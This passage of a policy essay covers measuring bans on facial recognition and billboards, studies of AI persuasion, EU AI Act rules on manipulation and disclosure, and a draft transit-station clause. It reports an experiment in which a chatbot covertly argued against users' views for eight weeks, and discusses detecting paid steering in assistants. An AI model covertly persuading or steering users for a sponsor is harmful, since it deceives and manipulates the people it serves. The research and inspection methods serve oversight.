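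In October 2025 the force began a trial of cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London, and early in 2026 it reported about 100 arrests and a 12 per cent drop in crime in the area. Without a comparison area, nobody can tell how much of the drop the cameras caused. Ordinary cameras may achieve as much. In 2019 Eric Piza and three colleagues reviewed forty years of research on CCTV and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent on average in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them, mostly because of large effects in car parks.

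Supporters of bans can misuse figures in the same way. San Francisco recorded 35 homicides in 2024, its lowest total in about sixty years, while its ban on facial recognition was in force. But homicides fell in most large American cities that year. No study seems to compare cities that banned the technology with similar cities that kept it.

### What to measure before a ban begins

A city can avoid most of these problems cheaply if it starts collecting data early. The table lists the minimum it should record, ideally for a year before the ban, both in the city itself and in a similar city without a ban.

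| Question | Advertising | Facial analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Did it disappear? | Signs on a random sample of streets, with photographs | Devices running the software, from inspections and vendors' lists |
| Did the harm fall? | Residents' ratings of their streets, accidents near signs, purchases of banned products | People wrongly stopped, by ethnic group, and templates stored |
| Did it move? | Panels in malls and stations, advertising spending by medium | Searches that other forces run on request, new systems just outside the boundary |
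| What did it cost? | City income, jobs at sign companies | Arrests per officer-hour, cases solved |

The samples needn't be large. If a city photographs 400 randomly chosen stretches of street and finds billboards on half of them, the true share is probably between 45% and 55%. If it surveys 1,000 people before the ban and another 1,000 afterwards, it can detect a change in opinion of about four or five percentage points. Wrongful stops are too rare to measure by sampling, so the police would have to record every one, and a small city might need several years of records to see a trend.

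A city could also introduce the ban in stages. São Paulo could have phased in its ban over a year, taking its thirty or so subprefectures, or districts, in random order and comparing the early starters with the late ones. Billboard companies would have had time to move their signs into the districts still waiting, so the city would have had to freeze new permits everywhere on the first day.

Police can run a fairer test of live facial recognition before the council votes on it. On each day of a trial, they could toss a coin to decide whether to run the software, and send the same number of officers to the same street either way. After a few months, the council would know how many extra arrests the software produced, and what kind. An outside body should choose the days and keep the records, because a force that wants to keep its cameras has a reason to send out its best officers when the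 software is running.

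## Writing rules for persuasive AI in public places

A city can still collect baseline figures on persuasive AI, because very little of it has reached streets and stations. Most of the AI that the advertising trade talks about in 2026 buys, sells or designs advertisements and doesn't interact with passers-by.

### What is installed and what is only announced

The closest thing to a talking billboard so far is the animated "Lil' shop assistant" that K-Supermarket, a Finnish grocery chain, is piloting on advertising screens in three shopping centres, in Helsinki, Lappeenranta and Tampere. A microphone picks up what a passer-by says, and an AI model replies aloud with a recipe from a database prepared for it. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Finnish grocery chain K-Supermarket lays claim to AI powered recipe ideas* describes it as the first known deployment in an open public space, after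 limited trials in Asia and at American events. The article doesn't give the number of people who have talked to it.

Other systems adapt to a place rather than a person. The storage company PODS sent a truck carrying a digital billboard through 299 New York neighbourhoods, with more than 6,000 AI-written messages tailored to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that visits to the company's website rose by 60 per cent. According to Microsoft's promotional account *Kinetic Reimagining in-store advertising with AI*, a few Circle K shops in Ireland have had screens showing advertisements based on customers' habits since about 2020.

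Most of the announcements in 2026 were about buying ad space, and the ads bought this way may be quite ordinary. In June, Intersection, one of the companies behind New York's LinkNYC kiosks, let advertisers plan and reserve its street screens through ChatGPT and Claude (Digital Signage Today's *Intersection opens OOH network to AI platforms* (2026)). In July, one company's AI agent sold an outdoor campaign to another company's agent (Digital Signage Today's *Broadsign AI agent executes agentic AI OOH campaign* (2026)).

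Robots have a longer but poorer record. The Japanese company SoftBank began putting its humanoid robot Pepper in shops in 2014 and stopped making it in 2020. Pepper greeted customers mostly from scripts, and current language models would hold a far better conversation. Cameras that estimate age, software that writes advertisements and screens that talk all exist, but no operator appears to have combined them in regular service.

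### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral.

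The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

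The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more text, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, largely regardless of whether the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

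The effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for people to use for their own purposes. They let American voters get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

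The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1. That 1-point change could easily be chance (the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7), though a finer scale of three questions did show a small effect. Four in ten people in the covert group never received the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did typically saw 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

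The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects mostly disappear within months. But timing probably explains only part of the gap. Even among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert message in the day before the survey, the covert message had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

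Other experiments also find that conversations with AI persuade people more than advertisements do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found this for campaign advertisements in two surveys with 19,145 people. An earlier study in *Nature*, summarised by the American think tank AEI, found that about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections.

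### From a paid survey to a railway platform

The participants in these experiments were paid to talk, while train passengers are unpaid and may be in a hurry. If one passenger in 200 stops at a talking screen and the conversation moves that person by the full 21 points, the average over all passengers moves by 21 / 200, or about a tenth of a point. The average effect therefore depends as much on the share of people who stop as on the skill of the AI, and nobody seems to have published a figure for that share in a public place.

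Speech would also slow the AI down. At a typical 150 words a minute, reading out one of its 294-word replies would take about two minutes. A talking kiosk would therefore work at roughly human speed, where the AI only matched the coached debaters. Even so, most stations have no salesperson at all, and an operator could install the equivalent of a coached debater on every platform. A kiosk could also display text on a screen while it talks.

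The experiments mostly concerned politics, and none involved a purchase. The donation study comes closest to persuasion in public places because it compared AI with street canvassers. But the canvassers couldn't use their faces or voices, which may be their main advantage in person. Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, whereas a kiosk in the European Union would have to disclose this. Disclosure may not make much difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

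### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using an AI system that works through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if several further conditions hold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out these conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, meaning that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

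Article 5(1)(b) has similar conditions but covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. One example in the Commission's guidelines is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

Neither ban requires proof that the company meant to do harm. But each condition is an obstacle for a regulator, and the biggest is probably the requirement that the harm be significant. The Commission recognises physical, psychological and financial harm, and tells regulators to weigh its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the people affected are, so the result depends on the facts of each case.

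Suppose 100 passengers talk to a kiosk that sells phone contracts, and 31 buy one, when only ten would have done so otherwise. If the kiosk put nobody off, it caused 21 of the sales, but nobody can say which ones. If each of those 21 buyers overpays by €240 over two years, the regulator has to argue that either €240 per person or €5,040 across the group is a significant harm. It must also show that the kiosk manipulated people instead of merely convincing them, even though every conversation was different. The company can answer that it obeyed consumer and data protection law, which the guidelines count in its favour. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that using AI to suit advertising to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative if the advertising follows those laws.

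The threshold is high for a good reason. Without it, a ban on influencing decisions could cover any shop with a persuasive assistant. But it also means that Article 5 will seldom help an authority that just doesn't want its passengers pestered.

### What a machine must disclose

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, are much easier to apply because nobody has to prove harm. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this covers voice assistants, avatars and humanoid robots, but not systems that only recommend things. The duty therefore applies to a screen that talks to people but not to one that silently picks an advertisement.

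Suppliers don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI when this is obvious, but they can't rely on that exception if the general public, including children and people with cognitive disabilities, may use the system. In most cases, one clear notice before the conversation starts is enough. A musical tone alone is not sufficient, and neither is calling the machine an "assistant". The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or long conversations with vulnerable people.

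Anyone who uses software to sort people by age or sex from their faces must also tell them. The guidelines suggest a visible notice at every entrance to a room where this happens, so a shopping centre in the EU could no longer disclose it only in a long privacy policy, as Cadillac Fairview did in Canada.

For posters, the important duty is to label deep fakes, which the Act defines widely enough to include some pictures of products. An AI-generated picture of a burger that looks better than the real one needs a label if it could mislead people about the product, but a cartoonish film of mice arguing about cheese doesn't. The duty falls on whoever used the AI, usually the advertising agency, and not on companies that only commission or display the advertisement. A transit authority that wants to be sure of labels therefore has to require them in its own contract.

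### Forbidding the format

São Paulo's council banned billboards as a format, so inspectors could act on any billboard they found without proving that it had harmed anyone. European broadcasting law also forbids subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, without requiring proof of harm.

The method works better for conversation than for facial analysis, because a machine can't hold a sales conversation unnoticed. Passengers who hear a kiosk recommend a bank can report it as easily as they could report a billboard. Personalised advertisements are harder to catch, since a passenger who sees one can't tell that someone else would have seen a different one.

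A format ban also forbids harmless things, such as a supermarket screen that suggests a soup. Its defenders have to argue that passengers, who can hardly avoid stations, should be able to walk through them without getting a sales pitch from a machine, even for a good product.

### A transit authority drafts a clause

Suppose a transit authority runs 100 stations with 2,000 advertising screens, under a contract that lasts until 2031. It first lists, for each screen, whether it has a microphone or camera, what information determines which advertisement appears, and who supplies the software. It can't simply separate advertising screens from information screens, because one device often does both. Fortune (2016) described displays in a New York subway station that mixed advertisements with train announcements and measured their audience partly through passengers' phones.

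The inventory finds that 1,900 screens play a fixed loop, 90 change with the weather or train delays, and 10 are talking screens on trial. The authority drafts this clause:

> 1. No person may use a device in a station to advertise (a) by holding or inviting a conversation with a member of the public, or (b) by choosing, writing or changing an advertisement using information about anyone near the device.
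> 2. To advertise is to promote a product, service, cause or candidate in return for payment or any other benefit.
> 3. A device is any screen, kiosk, robot or other equipment that a passenger has not brought.
> 4. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a travel assistant that the authority has approved, if it starts a conversation only when a passenger asks, first tells the passenger that it is an AI system, and gives answers that nobody has paid to influence. Passengers must be able to get the same help in another way.

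Paragraph 1 doesn't mention AI, so an inspector doesn't have to prove that a machine uses it, and the operator can't avoid the rule by calling its software something else.

| System | Station clause | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement that changes with train delays | Allowed | No duty to disclose the selection |
| AI-written messages for each neighbourhood | Allowed | Allowed, unless they exploit poverty or another listed vulnerability and significant harm is likely |
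| Advertisement chosen by the viewer's estimated age | Banned | Allowed with a notice |
| Supermarket's talking recipe assistant | Banned | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI |
| Robot guide that recommends cafés for a fee | Banned | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI |
| Travel assistant without sponsors | Allowed on conditions | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI |
| Poster with a code that opens a chatbot on a phone | Allowed | Allowed if the chatbot discloses that it is AI |

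The clause has two problems. An operator could reasonably argue that a count of people on the platform is not information about "anyone". The definition of advertising also covers a kiosk that a health department funds to persuade smokers to quit. The authority could exempt public bodies, but then officials would choose which causes may use the most persuasive machine in the station.

### Contract terms and removal

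The authority owns the sites, so it can put the clause into its contract as well as its by-laws. Transport for London was acting as an owner of advertising space when it restricted junk food posters. The contract should require a person at the operator to approve the finished file of every advertisement before it appears. This requirement rules out text that software writes on the spot, and it matters more now that software agents can agree sales with each other. The operator should be liable for whatever its software agents accept. The contract should also forbid microphones in advertising screens and require labels on AI-made pictures that could mislead.

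The current contract runs until 2031, so the authority may have to pay for an early change. Suppose each talking screen cost €8,000, should last four years and is one year old. The unrecovered cost is €6,000 a screen, or €60,000 for all ten. If the authority waits until 1,000 screens of the same age can talk, the bill would be €6 million. It should therefore forbid new talking screens at once and give the operator 90 days to remove the ten microphones. Switching off the software would be quicker, but passengers couldn't check that it was off.

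### Inspecting a conversation

Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in its words, so outsiders can look for it. Inspectors can ask the travel assistant ordinary questions, such as where to buy coffee, and see whether it keeps naming one chain. In the Velez experiment, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. If a sponsor's name came up that often, 100 test conversations would have a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰) of including it at least once. The inspector would still have to recognise that the mention was paid for, so the authority also needs to see the supplier's contracts and its instructions to the model.

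To catch personalised posters, the authority can send two inspectors who look very different, such as a woman of 25 and a man of 60, to stand alone in front of the same screen 20 times each. If she sees a cosmetics advertisement on 12 visits and he sees it on 4, the authority has enough reason to open the screen and read its logs, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 45 such tests.

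### The likely lawsuit

The operator or an advertiser will probably sue, and in the United States it will argue that the restriction violates free speech. An authority that controls its own advertising space has a better defence than a city that regulates advertising on private land, which courts judge by the commercial speech test. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Shaker Heights, Ohio, refuse political advertisements on its public transport while accepting commercial ones. Courts often ask only whether limits like these are reasonable and neutral between viewpoints, and the clause treats every cause and candidate alike.

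The advertiser's best argument is that nobody has to talk to a screen. Passengers can't avoid seeing a billboard, but a passenger who asks a supermarket's screen for a recipe wants the answer. This makes the ban on conversations that passengers start the weakest part of the clause. The authority can reply that talking screens draw crowds on narrow platforms, and that people in the experiments were bad at spotting false claims. If its lawyers are worried, it could ban only devices that speak first or beckon, and allow commercial conversation in station shops but not on platforms.

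A European operator would more likely argue that the AI Act bars local limits on AI. In response, the authority should justify the clause on grounds of crowding, noise and passengers' comfort, and point out that the clause applies whether or not a machine uses AI.

### Directions, disabled travellers and phones

A spoken assistant could help a blind passenger looking for a platform or a tourist who can't read the signs. The clause allows one, but a blind passenger may not find the button that starts a conversation, so the authority should permit a soft locating tone or a spoken request for help. Spoken requests require a microphone that is always on, so the supplier should have to process the sound inside the device and discard it until someone asks for help.

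Deciding who should pay for the assistants is harder. An operator may offer them free in return for the right to mention sponsors, just as companies supply bus shelters in return for posters. A screen can be both an advertising screen and a service point, but the operator will say that the machine isn't advertising at all. Sampo Pihlaja, whose studio built the Finnish assistant, argues that once a screen can answer questions "it stops being an advertising screen and becomes a service point". The authority should pay for the assistants from its own budget, because if it accepts sponsors, blind passengers will have to listen to advertisements to find their train while everyone else can read the signs without hearing any.

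The clause protects passengers who don't take out a phone, though opponents will also call it pointless because a passenger can have the same conversation on a phone. Advertising did move to phones after São Paulo's ban, and a poster with a code could send people there within seconds, so the clause will do little to reduce the total amount of persuasion. But on a phone the user mostly decides what to talk about, which is one reason the covert chatbot had so few openings, whereas an advertiser chooses the topic at a station kiosk.

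### Measuring the rule

The authority could use the 90 days before the microphones are removed to measure how many people stop to talk to the ten screens. It could switch the screens' conversation on and off on randomly chosen days, count the people who pass and those who talk, and ask some of both groups what they bought. If 50 of 10,000 passers-by stop, the true share is probably between 0.36 and 0.64 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether talking screens bother many people or interest only a few.

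Afterwards it should count scans of the codes on posters to see how much of the persuasion has moved to phones. It should also time how long blind passengers take to reach the right platform with and without the assistant. If almost nobody talked to the screens, it can allow conversations that passengers start and keep the ban on machines that speak first. It should repeat the count before it signs the 2031 contract, because people who now walk past talking screens may be used to them by then.
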